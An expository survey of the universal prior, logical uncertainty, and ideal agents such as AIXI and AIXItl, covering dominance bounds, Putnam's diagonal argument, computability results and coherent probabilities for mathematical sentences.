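# Logical uncertainty and the universal prior in the design of agents

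## The universal prior and uncertainty about logical facts

The universal prior assigns probabilities to data before any have arrived. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. In Solomonoff induction, a predictor starts from this prior and conditions on the data it has seen so far. Such a predictor learns any pattern that a computer can generate, and theorists have used it to build mathematical models of ideal agents.

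A predictor based on the universal prior has two faults as a blueprint for an actual agent. It needs the output of every program, including programs that nobody has time to run. It is also too complex to be one of the programs it considers, so it has trouble with a world that contains itself or similar reasoners. The first fault is part of the wider subject of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that logic or computation already settles but that nobody has worked out. Nearly all the evidence on both faults is mathematical. Some of it consists of theorems with stated assumptions, and a good deal is informal argument about what the theorems mean for agents.

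### Programs and their lengths

In 1936 Alan Turing described a hypothetical machine with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. According to the Church-Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. A universal machine can simulate every other machine from a description of it, much as a computer runs different software. The description is the program, which here is always a string of zeros and ones.

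Programs need a format that shows where each one ends. A prefix-free code provides this by requiring that no complete program is the beginning of another. If 01 is a program, then 010 and 0111 are not. If the machine's input comes from coin flips, the chance that the flips spell out a particular program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. Because of the restriction, no two programs can come up in the same run, so these chances add up to at most one.

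The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a random thousand-digit number with a thousand 9s in a row. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while a program for the random number has to contain the number. For a probabilistic hypothesis $\mu$, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Solomonoff introduced the measure before Kolmogorov did, as an auxiliary to his prior, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*.

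He also proved the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of universal machine matters. A translator from one machine's programs to another's has a fixed length, so a string's complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. But the constant can be enormous. For any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, because a designer can build the string into the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance and assume a "natural" machine with no built-in bias towards particular strings, though they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Every statement below that holds "up to a constant" depends on the choice of machine.

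### The universal prior and dominance

Let $U$ be a universal machine that may go on printing forever. The universal prior gives a string $x$ the probability

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$. To avoid counting a program again with useless padding, the sum takes only minimal programs, which would no longer print $x$ if they lost their last bit. Put differently, $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine prints $x$ first when its input is a stream of fair coin flips. Every program that fits the data contributes, and a program one bit longer than another contributes half as much. To predict, one divides: the probability that $y$ follows $x$ is $M(y\mid x)=M(xy)/M(x)$.

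$M$ is a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that it may lose mass as a string grows. Some programs print $x$ and then halt or run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of $x$ followed by each possible next bit sum to less than the probability of $x$, i.e. $M(x0)+M(x1)<M(x)$. Rescaling at each step restores the missing mass, but the result is less computable than $M$.

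Although the sum mentions only deterministic programs, it covers chance as well. A short program that copies the rest of its random input to the output turns the machine into a fair coin. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, sets out the general fact, which goes back to Solomonoff and Leonid Levin. Up to a constant factor, $M$ equals a weighted sum over every semimeasure $\nu$ whose values an algorithm can approach from below, and the weight of each is $2^{-K(\nu)}$. From this form one can read off the property called dominance. For every such $\nu$ and every string $x$,

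$$M(x)\;\ge\; c\cdot 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

with a constant $c$ that does not depend on $x$. However long the string gets, $M$ never gives it less than a fixed fraction of the probability that any hypothesis in the class gives it.

### The bound on prediction error

Dominance yields a learning guarantee in a few lines. Suppose that the data come from a computable source $\mu$, and write $w$ for the fixed fraction, so that $M(x)\ge w\,\mu(x)$ for all $x$. Then

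$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}\le\ln\frac1w .$$

The probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its bits, so the logarithm on the left splits into a sum with one term per bit. Now average over the strings that $\mu$ generates. The average of the $t$-th term is the expected relative entropy $d_t$ between the true probabilities for the next bit and the predictor's, a standard measure of how far a forecast falls short of the truth. The whole sum $\sum_t \mathbf{E}[d_t]$ therefore stays below $\ln(1/w)$. For a true probability $y$ and a forecast $z$, an elementary inequality gives $2(y-z)^2\le d$. It follows that

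$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\frac1w\;=\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+O(1),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before the $t$-th.

Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives this argument for mixtures that are proper probability distributions. The argument also holds for semimeasures, because missing mass can only increase the relative entropy, and *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) states the bound for them. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that Solomonoff published his first error estimate 14 years after the prior.

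An infinite sum of squared errors can stay finite only if the errors shrink to zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The bound also limits how often the forecasts can be badly off. For a source of complexity 100 bits, the bound is about 35, ignoring the constant, so the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. The bound doesn't determine when those misses occur. If the source is a program that changes its behaviour late, they might all come after a long run of accurate forecasts.

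Sharper results exist for particular cases. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a source that endlessly repeats one image with a complexity of a million bits. The bound on total errors is then on the order of a million, but after the image has been shown once, a bound on future errors drops to almost nothing, because it depends on the complexity of the source given what the predictor has already seen. They also point out that after $n$ ones in a row, $M$ assigns a zero a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$. Oddly, this makes a break in the pattern more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 is the simpler number, though both probabilities are tiny.

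### Two hypotheses at work

A mixture of only two hypotheses shows the mechanism. Let "the bits come from a fair coin" have weight $2^{-3}$ and "the bits alternate, starting with 0" have weight $2^{-6}$, as if their shortest programs were 3 and 6 bits long. The data turn out to be 010101 and so on. After $n$ bits the coin hypothesis has given the data probability $2^{-n}$, and the alternation hypothesis has given them probability 1. The odds in favour of alternation are

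$$\frac{2^{-6}\cdot 1}{2^{-3}\cdot 2^{-n}}=2^{\,n-3}.$$

The odds on the alternation program start at 8 to 1 against, are even after 3 bits, and reach 128 to 1 in favour after 10. The probability that the next bit continues the pattern is 5/9 at first, 3/4 after 3 bits, and 0.996 after 10. For each extra bit in the program's length, it would take one more observation to reach the same odds.

If we rescale the two weights to sum to one, alternation has weight 1/9, so the total squared error is at most $\tfrac12\ln 9$, or about 1.10. The actual total over the infinite run is about 0.57, about half the bound.

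### What a machine can and cannot work out

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and it matters how incomputable it is. A quantity is computable if an algorithm can calculate it to any requested accuracy. It is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce rising lower bounds that converge on it. It is limit computable if an algorithm can produce guesses that converge on it, with no way to know how close the latest guess is. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) liken such an algorithm to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment to give a preliminary answer. If a quantity is not limit computable, no ordinary machine can produce guesses that converge on it. Doing so requires an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no algorithm can decide. A halting oracle, for instance, reports whether any given program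 ever stops.

The prior $M$ is lower semicomputable, because one can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ has finished printing $x$. Predictions are harder to compute because the conditional probability $M(xy)/M(x)$ is a quotient. Raising the lower bound on the numerator raises the estimate, while raising the lower bound on the denominator reduces it. Leike and Hutter prove that the conditional probability is limit computable, and no better than limit computable. The same holds for the rescaled version of $M$. If one instead discards every program that eventually stops printing, the result is not limit computable for at least some universal machines. Leike and Hutter treat limit computability as the minimum requirement for any ideal model, because they consider an ideal that nobody can approximate useless. Solomonoff induction meets this requirement,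 but only narrowly.

Their proof that $M$ is not computable is by contradiction. If $M$ were computable, a program could compute its forecast for each next bit and print 0 whenever $M$ gave 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. $M$ would then give each printed bit a probability of at most one half, and the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But because a program generates the sequence, dominance would keep that probability above some fixed positive number for every $t$, which contradicts the bound $2^{-t}$ when $t$ is large.

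Hutter proves that a semimeasure cannot dominate all computable probability distributions if an algorithm can compute it to any desired accuracy. A predictor with this dominance property is therefore uncomputable, whatever weights it uses.

### Not knowing what a known program outputs

In the example with the coin and the alternating bits, the uncertainty was about the source, and every new observation was relevant. Suppose instead that we have the source code of a program that computes the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) and prints 1 if that digit is odd. We know exactly which program it is, and observing the outside world would not help, but nobody knows what it prints. This kind of uncertainty is called logical, whereas uncertainty about the source is empirical. The LessWrong wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* uses this digit as its standard example and gives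 0.5 as the intuitive probability that it is odd. MIRI's *New report*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one that knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. Soares and Fallenstein held that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty and that no satisfactory theory of it yet existed.

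Probability theory normally rules it out by assumption. Bayes' rule turns a prior belief in a hypothesis $h$ into a posterior belief after evidence $e$:

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)} .$$

Under the universal prior, $P(h)$ is easy to compute for a given program because it depends only on the program's length. The likelihood $P(e\mid h)$, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, is harder to compute because one has to work out what the hypothesis implies, which for a program means running it. Bayes' rule presupposes that the reasoner has already done this work. This assumption, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, is called logical omniscience.

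The assumption is harmless for coins and alternating bits, because their likelihoods are easy to work out. It causes trouble with a third hypothesis, that the bits are the parities of the digits of pi from the googolth digit onward. The program for this hypothesis is short, so its prior weight is not negligible. When the first bit arrives, its likelihood under the hypothesis is either 1 or 0, so the hypothesis either keeps its weight or is ruled out. A reasoner that has not computed the digit cannot tell which. It could use 0.5 as a stopgap, but if it does so for every bit, the pi hypothesis assigns the same probabilities as the fair coin and never gains on it, even if the pi hypothesis is true. In that case, a logically omniscient predictor would double the hypothesis's odds relative to the fair coin with each bit.

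Approximating $M$ from below does not supply the missing beliefs either. A program adds nothing to the lower bound until it has printed the data, so at any finite time the approximation treats a slow program that will eventually print the data the same as one that never will. The approximation converges in the limit, but a real agent has to act before then, when the approximation contains no estimate of what the unfinished programs are likely to do.

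LessWrong gives an argument against repairing the theory by naively assigning mathematical statements probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Let P be the true statement about the digit's parity and Q the false one. In classical logic anything follows from a falsehood, so Q implies that the person betting on the digit wins a billion dollars. If Q has probability 0.5, the bet looks worth at least half a billion. This is absurd, so a reasoner who gives weight to a false statement cannot also accept everything that follows from it.

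Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) writes that logic and deduction play no fundamental role in his theory of ideal agents but emerge from it, and he considers this a strength of the theory. That seems right for the ideal, because a predictor for which every computation has already finished does not need to deduce anything. But the ideal gives little guidance to a reasoner with limited computing time, which has to decide what to believe about the computations it has not finished.

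### Realizability

The second assumption behind the bound on prediction error is that the agent's prior gives positive weight $w$ to the true source, the process that generates the data. This condition is called realizability, or the grain of truth. Hutter calls it essential, and it is the reason for making the class of hypotheses as large as possible. The universal prior satisfies it whenever the data come from a computable source, deterministic or random. Defenders of the theory argue that requiring a computable source is a weak assumption, since every physical theory in use makes computable predictions.

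The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number lies outside the class, yet Rathmanner and Hutter show that $M$ predicts it nearly as well as any computable Bayesian mixture does, even one that covers all possible biases. This works because there are computable biases arbitrarily close to the true one.

That solution fails when the data depend on the predictor. The proof above used a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one $M$ predicts. This sequence still exists when $M$ is the real, uncomputable prior, and a machine with a halting oracle could print it. No ordinary program can, so the sequence has no weight of its own in the prior, and $M$ never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Anyone able to build the predictor could also build an environment that produces this sequence.

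The universal prior $M$ is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class of semimeasures that it mixes, and its hypotheses include a source that emits data with the probabilities of $M$. But other players, markets and the agent's own future choices act on predictions rather than sampling from a prior. Predictions are only limit computable, which puts such processes outside the class. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, plans for maximum expected reward under a universal prior over environments. Its setup hides this difficulty because *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as separate machines, neither of which has access to the other's working memory.

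Research on these problems has pursued two questions. The first is how a reasoner should hold beliefs about computations it has not finished, and revise them as it thinks longer. The logical inductors of 2016, algorithms that price mathematical sentences as a market would, are an attempt to answer this. The second is how a predictor can include things as complex as itself among its hypotheses, so that its guarantees still apply in a world that contains it.

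## 1963 to 2005: from Putnam's objection to the agent AIXI

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff published the universal prior, the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to Rudolf Carnap's search for a formula that gives the degree to which any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design of a learning machine and set out to prove that a best possible learning machine cannot exist. His argument used a sequence constructed to make a given predictor fail.

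### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam made two demands on the machine. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the probability it assigns to the correct next bit should eventually rise above one half and stay there. He thought this demand was fair because scientists would find such a pattern sooner or later. Second, the machine should be computable, because otherwise nobody could use it as a method.

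No machine meets both demands. The proof takes any computable predictor $P$ and applies the construction that showed $M$ to be uncomputable. A program runs $P$ on the bits written so far, then writes 0 if $P$ gives a probability above one half to the next bit being 1, and writes 1 otherwise. It repeats this forever. The resulting sequence is a computable pattern, but $P$ never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

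Laplace's rule of succession is easy to defeat. After $n$ bits of which $k$ were ones, it gives the next bit a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being 1. At each step we write the bit the rule makes less likely, or 1 if the two are equally likely. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so we write 1. It rises to 2/3, so we write 0. It returns to 1/2, so we write 1, and then rises to 3/5, so we write 0. The resulting sequence is 101010 and so on, which has an obvious pattern. A more sophisticated predictor fails on a less obvious sequence, but that sequence is never much more complex than the predictor, because the program that generates it is only a few lines longer than the predictor's own.

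Putnam's example of a pattern was that the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish this, so a reconstruction of those methods should be able to establish it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Carnap cared only about laws of finite span, in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it.

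Putnam also believed that his argument was a problem for Carnap in particular. He said that scientists accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data, and that this procedure finds any computable pattern that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg rejected this part of Putnam's case in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), building on earlier criticism by Kevin Kelly and colleagues. The procedure relies on a stream of proposals from outside, and no algorithm can list all the computable patterns without also listing programs that get stuck. A Bayesian who takes hypotheses from outside does just as well. The diagonal argument therefore applies to every fixed method of prediction, Bayesian or not.

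Putnam wanted Carnap's formula to cover a language rich enough for all of science, but this goal also conflicts with computability. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) find that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to sentences that include arithmetic all produce uncomputable ones.

### The universal prior's escape and its cost

The bound on prediction error shows that the universal prior $M$ meets Putnam's first demand, so it must fail the second. Solomonoff and Levin tried to keep it as close to computable as possible.

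Their solution has a precedent in the theory of programs. Suppose a single program $f(i,x)$ could reproduce the $i$-th program on input $x$, for a list of all programs that always halt. Then $g(x)=f(x,x)+1$ would always halt, but it would differ from the $i$-th program on input $i$, for every $i$. So no such $f$ exists. If we admit programs that may run forever, the contradiction disappears, because $f(i,i)$ may never return a value, and then neither does $g(i)$. Universal machines exist for this larger class. Semimeasures extend the class of measures in a similar way, and the probability mass they lose corresponds to the missing values. No computable measure dominates all the others, but the lower semicomputable semimeasure $M$ dominates all other lower semicomputable semimeasures.

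Sterkenburg looks for the best case that one could build on this. We could treat each semimeasure $\nu$ as a rival forecaster rather than a theory of where the data come from. Dominance then gives, for every string $x$,

$$\ln\frac{1}{M(x)}-\ln\frac{1}{\nu(x)}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w_\nu},$$

where $w_\nu$ is the fixed fraction from the dominance property. The left side is the difference in total logarithmic loss, a standard score that penalizes a forecaster for giving low probability to what happens. $M$ never falls behind any rival by more than a constant, even on data that no program generates. If the semimeasures were all the possible forecasters, $M$ would succeed whenever anyone could, and we would not have to assume that the world is computable.

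But a forecaster has to issue conditional probabilities, and those of $M$ are not lower semicomputable, as the previous section stated. Sterkenburg derives this from Putnam's argument. Suppose an algorithm could produce rising lower bounds on the forecasts of $M$. We could then try longer and longer runs of 1s until we found one after which the bound on the probability of another 1 passes one half. The search must succeed, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable. We write that run, then a 0, and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable, yet $M$ gives infinitely many of its bits a probability below one half, which contradicts the convergence theorem. The argument requires bounds that never fall, so it fails if the forecasts are only limit computable, because an estimate that has passed one half may later drop back.

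If limit-computable forecasters count as possible methods, $M$ has to match them, and it can't match them all. Putnam's original construction, run with a halting oracle, produces a limit-computable sequence on which $M$ never settles. The same happens at every higher level of computability reached by adding stronger halting oracles.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, also asks what it would mean to use such a predictor. Anyone who has to make a forecast must stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and fails on Putnam's sequence. Otherwise, the user needs an uncomputable ability to decide when to stop. Sterkenburg argues that calling $M$ an ideal that real methods approximate doesn't help much, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to $M$ for a suitable choice of universal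 machine.

Nobody disputes the mathematics, and the bound on prediction error still holds. But Solomonoff's larger ambition of 1964 fails. He wanted a system at least as good as any other that anyone might propose. Sterkenburg's complaint about approximations seems a little too strong if we fix one universal machine in advance, since we can then ask whether more computing time brings a method closer to $M$. But we still have no guarantee for any particular finite amount of computing time.

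### A mixture of computable measures only

Sterkenburg points out that a mixture of only the computable measures, without semimeasures, would be enough to learn every computable source. Such a mixture is a proper probability distribution. However, no algorithm can list exactly the programs that compute measures, and Hutter and Andrej Muchnik conjectured that a mixture of this kind is not even limit computable.

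In August 2026 Wyeth, one of Hutter's doctoral students, posted *An Anytime Algorithm for Mixing the Computable Measures*, which claims to give a limit-computable mixture of those measures. He developed the algorithm with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter. The post has not been peer reviewed, and Wyeth says there is a small chance it contains errors.

The algorithm is meant to turn every program into a computable measure without altering the programs that already compute one. At stage $s$, it runs a program for a limited number of steps and treats the outputs as estimates of the probabilities of strings. Each estimate confines a probability to a small interval. The algorithm checks that the intervals shrink properly and that the probabilities can add up, and it stops checking at the first failure or unfinished computation. It then uses a fixed rule to pick one measure that satisfies all the constraints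 collected so far.

As $s$ grows, the choice converges to a computable measure. If the program computes a measure, the constraints determine it. If it doesn't, only finitely many constraints accumulate, and the fixed rule determines the rest. Nobody can tell in general which case applies. The mixture is the sum of these measures with fixed positive weights.

This is consistent with Leike and Hutter's earlier result that discarding the programs that stop printing can destroy limit computability. Discarding a faulty program removes its weight, so the faulty programs can be identified from the total. Wyeth's algorithm keeps the weight and assigns it to a substitute measure.

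If the proof is right, semimeasures are less essential to a limit-computable theory of prediction than they had seemed. The new mixture and $M$ both give limit-computable predictions and learn every computable source. $M$'s one remaining advantage is that, on some infinite sequences, its logarithmic loss is lower than the mixture's by an unbounded amount. Wyeth has not checked the details for the exact weights that Hutter and Muchnik used, though he expects the method to work for those too.

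### AIXI

Hutter turned the predictor into an agent, AIXI, in 2000 and published a book on the theory in 2005. AIXI interacts with an environment in cycles. In cycle $t$ it chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and percepts.

An environment $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ to the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$, given the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which the environment does not predict. Percepts may depend on past actions but not on future ones. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments of this kind whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, and its prior mixes them:

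$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)} .$$

For a lifetime of $m$ cycles, AIXI chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The mixture $\xi$ weights each possible future, and the bracket adds up the rewards in that future. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action given everything the agent will have seen by then. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent can adapt its second action to the first percept. The percepts already received also appear inside $\xi$, so environments that gave them low probability count for less, as under Bayes' rule. With an infinite horizon, a discount factor shrinks later rewards so that the total stays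 finite.

Suppose there are only two environments and two cycles left. The agent can pull a safe lever or a risky one. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0.4. The risky lever always gives 0 in the first environment, which has weight 2/3, and 1 in the second, which has weight 1/3.

If the agent starts with the safe lever, it learns nothing. In the second cycle the safe lever is still worth 0.4 and the risky one 1/3, so it pulls the safe lever again, for a total of 0.8. If it starts with the risky lever, it finds out where it is. With probability 2/3 it gets nothing, switches to the safe lever and ends up with 0.4. With probability 1/3 it gets 1, pulls the same lever again and ends up with 2. The expected total is

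$$\tfrac23\cdot 0.4+\tfrac13\cdot 2\approx 0.93 .$$

So AIXI tries the risky lever first, even though that lever's expected immediate reward is lower. The formula needs no separate rule for exploring because its calculation of expected reward already includes the value of information. But AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its total reward. If the second environment had a weight below 1/4, AIXI would stay with the safe lever and never discover that the risky one was better.

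Hutter says he has strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. However, AIXI is guaranteed only to learn to predict the consequences of the actions it actually takes, and its prior may keep it from trying others. Later work on misleading priors showed that this weakness was much worse than it had seemed.

### Outside its own hypothesis class

AIXI considers a huge range of environments, but none of them can contain AIXI. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a diagonal argument for agents to prove that AIXI is not computable for any universal machine.

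If AIXI's policy were computable, someone could write an environment $\mu$ that simulates AIXI. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle from the first deviation onward. Since $\mu$ is computable, it has a positive weight $w_\mu$ in the prior. In $\mu$, AIXI follows its own policy, receives zeros, and learns to expect zeros, so the value it assigns to continuing falls towards 0. But $\mu$ has predicted every percept perfectly, so its weight has not fallen, and in $\mu$ a deviation would earn the maximum reward. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, AIXI must therefore value a deviation at $w_\mu$ or more. Once the value of continuing drops below $w_\mu$, AIXI prefers to deviate from the policy that it follows by definition, which is a contradiction.

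When two AIXIs play a game in which each sees the other's moves, each one's environment includes the other's policy. If the first AIXI's environment were in the class, it would be computable, because any lower semicomputable semimeasure that loses no mass is computable. The second AIXI's moves could then be computed from it, which the proof just given rules out. The same argument applies to the second AIXI's environment. Each player's prior therefore gives no separate weight to the environment it faces, and the learning theorem does not apply to either player. They might still learn to play well, but the theory does not imply that they will. The same problem arises for an agent that is physically part of the world it predicts, because that world includes the agent's own policy.

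### How uncomputable AIXI is

Logicians sort uncomputable problems into the arithmetical hierarchy by the form of the question that defines them. The class $\Sigma_1$ consists of questions of the form "is there a $k$ such that ...", where an algorithm can check the condition for each $k$. An example is "does this program halt?", which means "is there a step at which it stops?" The negations of these questions make up $\Pi_1$. The class $\Pi_2$ includes questions such as "does this program halt on every input?", which means "for every input, is there a step at which it stops?" Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" adds a level. A problem is in $\Delta_n$ if it is in both $\Sigma_n$ and $\Pi_n$. $\Delta_1$ contains the computable problems and $\Delta_2$ the limit-computable ones.

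The universal prior $M$ is in $\Sigma_1$, and its predictions are in $\Delta_2$. Planning raises the level, as the upper bounds that Leike and Hutter prove for agents show:

| Agent | Optimal actions | Actions within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, a computable measure | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |
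| AIXI with an infinite horizon, recursive definition | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |

Ties are difficult for an algorithm that only approximates values. In the lever example, if the safe lever paid 0.5 instead of 0.4, both first moves would be worth exactly 1. Either move would be fine, but the algorithm could never confirm that their values are equal. Tolerating a loss of $\varepsilon$ removes this difficulty, because the agent no longer has to determine which of two nearly equal actions is better.

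The other difficulty comes from lost mass, which can be interpreted as a chance that the environment ends. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends everything, while another gives a tiny reward once and lets the world continue without further reward. The original agent chooses the tiny reward. For some universal machines, even an approximately optimal version of this agent solves $\Pi_2$-hard problems, so no ordinary computer can approximate it. The recursive definition counts every reward that the agent receives before the end, and under it the approximately optimal agent is in $\Delta_2$. For the exact versions with a fixed lifetime or the recursive definition, the proven lower bounds are weaker than the upper bounds in the table,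 so their exact complexity remains open.

A limit-computable agent is still a long way from a usable one, because Sterkenburg's objection to limit-computable forecasts applies to actions too.

If we give the environment programs an ordinary halting oracle, they can compute the approximately optimal agent in the last row, so the enlarged class includes environments that contain such an agent. But an AIXI that plans over the enlarged class is a more powerful agent and lies outside that class, because the proof with the adversarial environment still works if we replace "computable" with "computable with the oracle". A stronger oracle has the same effect one level higher in the hierarchy. Sterkenburg makes this point for predictors. The reflective oracles of 2015 avoid the regress by answering some questions at random.

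### AIXItl and the search for proofs

Hutter also constructed a computable variant of AIXI called AIXItl. It considers only policies whose programs are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program must output a proposed action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXItl then takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

AIXItl uses a proof search to prevent programs from being selected because they overstate their expected reward. Before the first cycle, it checks all proofs up to a chosen length in a formal system that can describe Turing machines. It admits a program only if one of these proofs establishes that the program never reports more than its true expected reward under $\xi$. In every cycle, it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action of the one that reports the highest expected reward, so its own expected reward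 under $\xi$ is at least as high as that of any single admitted program.

In each cycle, AIXItl runs programs of up to $l$ bits for up to $t$ steps each, so its running time per cycle is of the order $t\cdot2^l$. If $l$ is 100, it runs about $10^{30}$ programs in every cycle. The time needed for its initial search also grows exponentially with the permitted length of proofs. Hutter describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with bounds $t$ and $l$. But those agents get only $t$ steps per cycle, while AIXItl uses about $2^l$ times as many, and the comparison excludes agents whose claims have no proof within the permitted length.

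AIXItl thus does not need logical omniscience, because it uses only what it can prove within a fixed length, but it has no degrees of belief about the rest. Suppose that past percepts have made it practically certain that the environment gives a reward of 1 for correctly naming the parity of the googolth digit of pi, and 0.01 for declining to answer. A person would guess and expect about 0.5. A program that guesses "odd" can validly predict a substantial reward only if the digit is odd. If no proof within the length limit settles the digit, AIXItl can't admit a program that makes this prediction, or one that does the same for "even". It therefore declines to answer and receives 0.01.

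## 1964 to 2018: probabilities for unproved mathematical sentences

AIXItl does not guess at what it cannot yet prove. An agent that does needs probabilities for mathematical sentences and rules that relate these probabilities to each other. The logician Haim Gaifman gave such rules in 1964, but they are too strict for any reasoner that runs on a computer. Much of the later work tries to relax them without making the probabilities arbitrary.

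### Coherence

Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sentence is provable if it follows from the axioms and refutable if its negation does. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that, if the axioms are consistent, some sentences are undecidable, meaning neither provable nor refutable. Some sentences remain undecidable even if more axioms are added, as long as the list stays consistent and an algorithm can produce it.

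A probability assignment $P$ over sentences is coherent if it meets two conditions:

1. $P(\varphi)=1$ whenever $\varphi$ is provable.
2. $P(\varphi\lor\psi)=P(\varphi)+P(\psi)$ whenever the axioms rule out that $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are both true.

It follows that refutable sentences get probability 0, that $P(\neg\varphi)=1-P(\varphi)$, and that a sentence is never more probable than its consequences. The probabilities of two sentences limit the probability of their conjunction but don't determine it. If $P(\varphi)=0.7$ and $P(\psi)=0.6$, the probability of the conjunction lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Hosni and Landes (2023) argue in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* that no formula could compute a conjunction's probability from those of its two parts. If $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ both have probability 1/2, such a formula would give "$\varphi$ and $\varphi$" the same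 value as "$\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$", but the first must be 1/2 and the second 0.

We can picture a coherent assignment of probabilities as a distribution over worlds, where each world makes every sentence either true or false without contradicting the axioms. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. In every world, the googolth digit of pi has the parity that a long enough calculation would give. A coherent reasoner therefore assigns "the digit is odd" a probability of either 0 or 1, and can be uncertain only about undecidable sentences. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, traces the observation that coherence requires logical omniscience to I. J. Good in 1950.

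### Gaifman's condition and Tarski's theorem

Gaifman added a condition for sentences that begin with "for every":

$$P(\forall x\,\varphi(x))=\lim_{n\to\infty}P\big(\varphi(0)\land\varphi(1)\land\dots\land\varphi(n)\big).$$

If the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, then a statement about every number is true whenever all its instances are true.

The condition matters for learning general laws. A law implies its instances, so after $n+1$ of them its probability is

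$$P\big(\forall x\,\varphi(x)\mid\varphi(0)\land\dots\land\varphi(n)\big)=\frac{P(\forall x\,\varphi(x))}{P(\varphi(0)\land\dots\land\varphi(n))} .$$

This ratio tends to 1 exactly when the denominator falls to the numerator and the numerator is positive. Gaifman's condition guarantees the first requirement, and the second holds if the law has a positive prior probability. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) construct an assignment that meets both. They list all the sentences that are true in some model where the language has enough names to express every difference between two functions. For the $i$-th sentence, they pick one such model in which it is true and give that model the weight $1/(i(i+1))$. The weights add up to 1, and every sentence on the list has positive probability.

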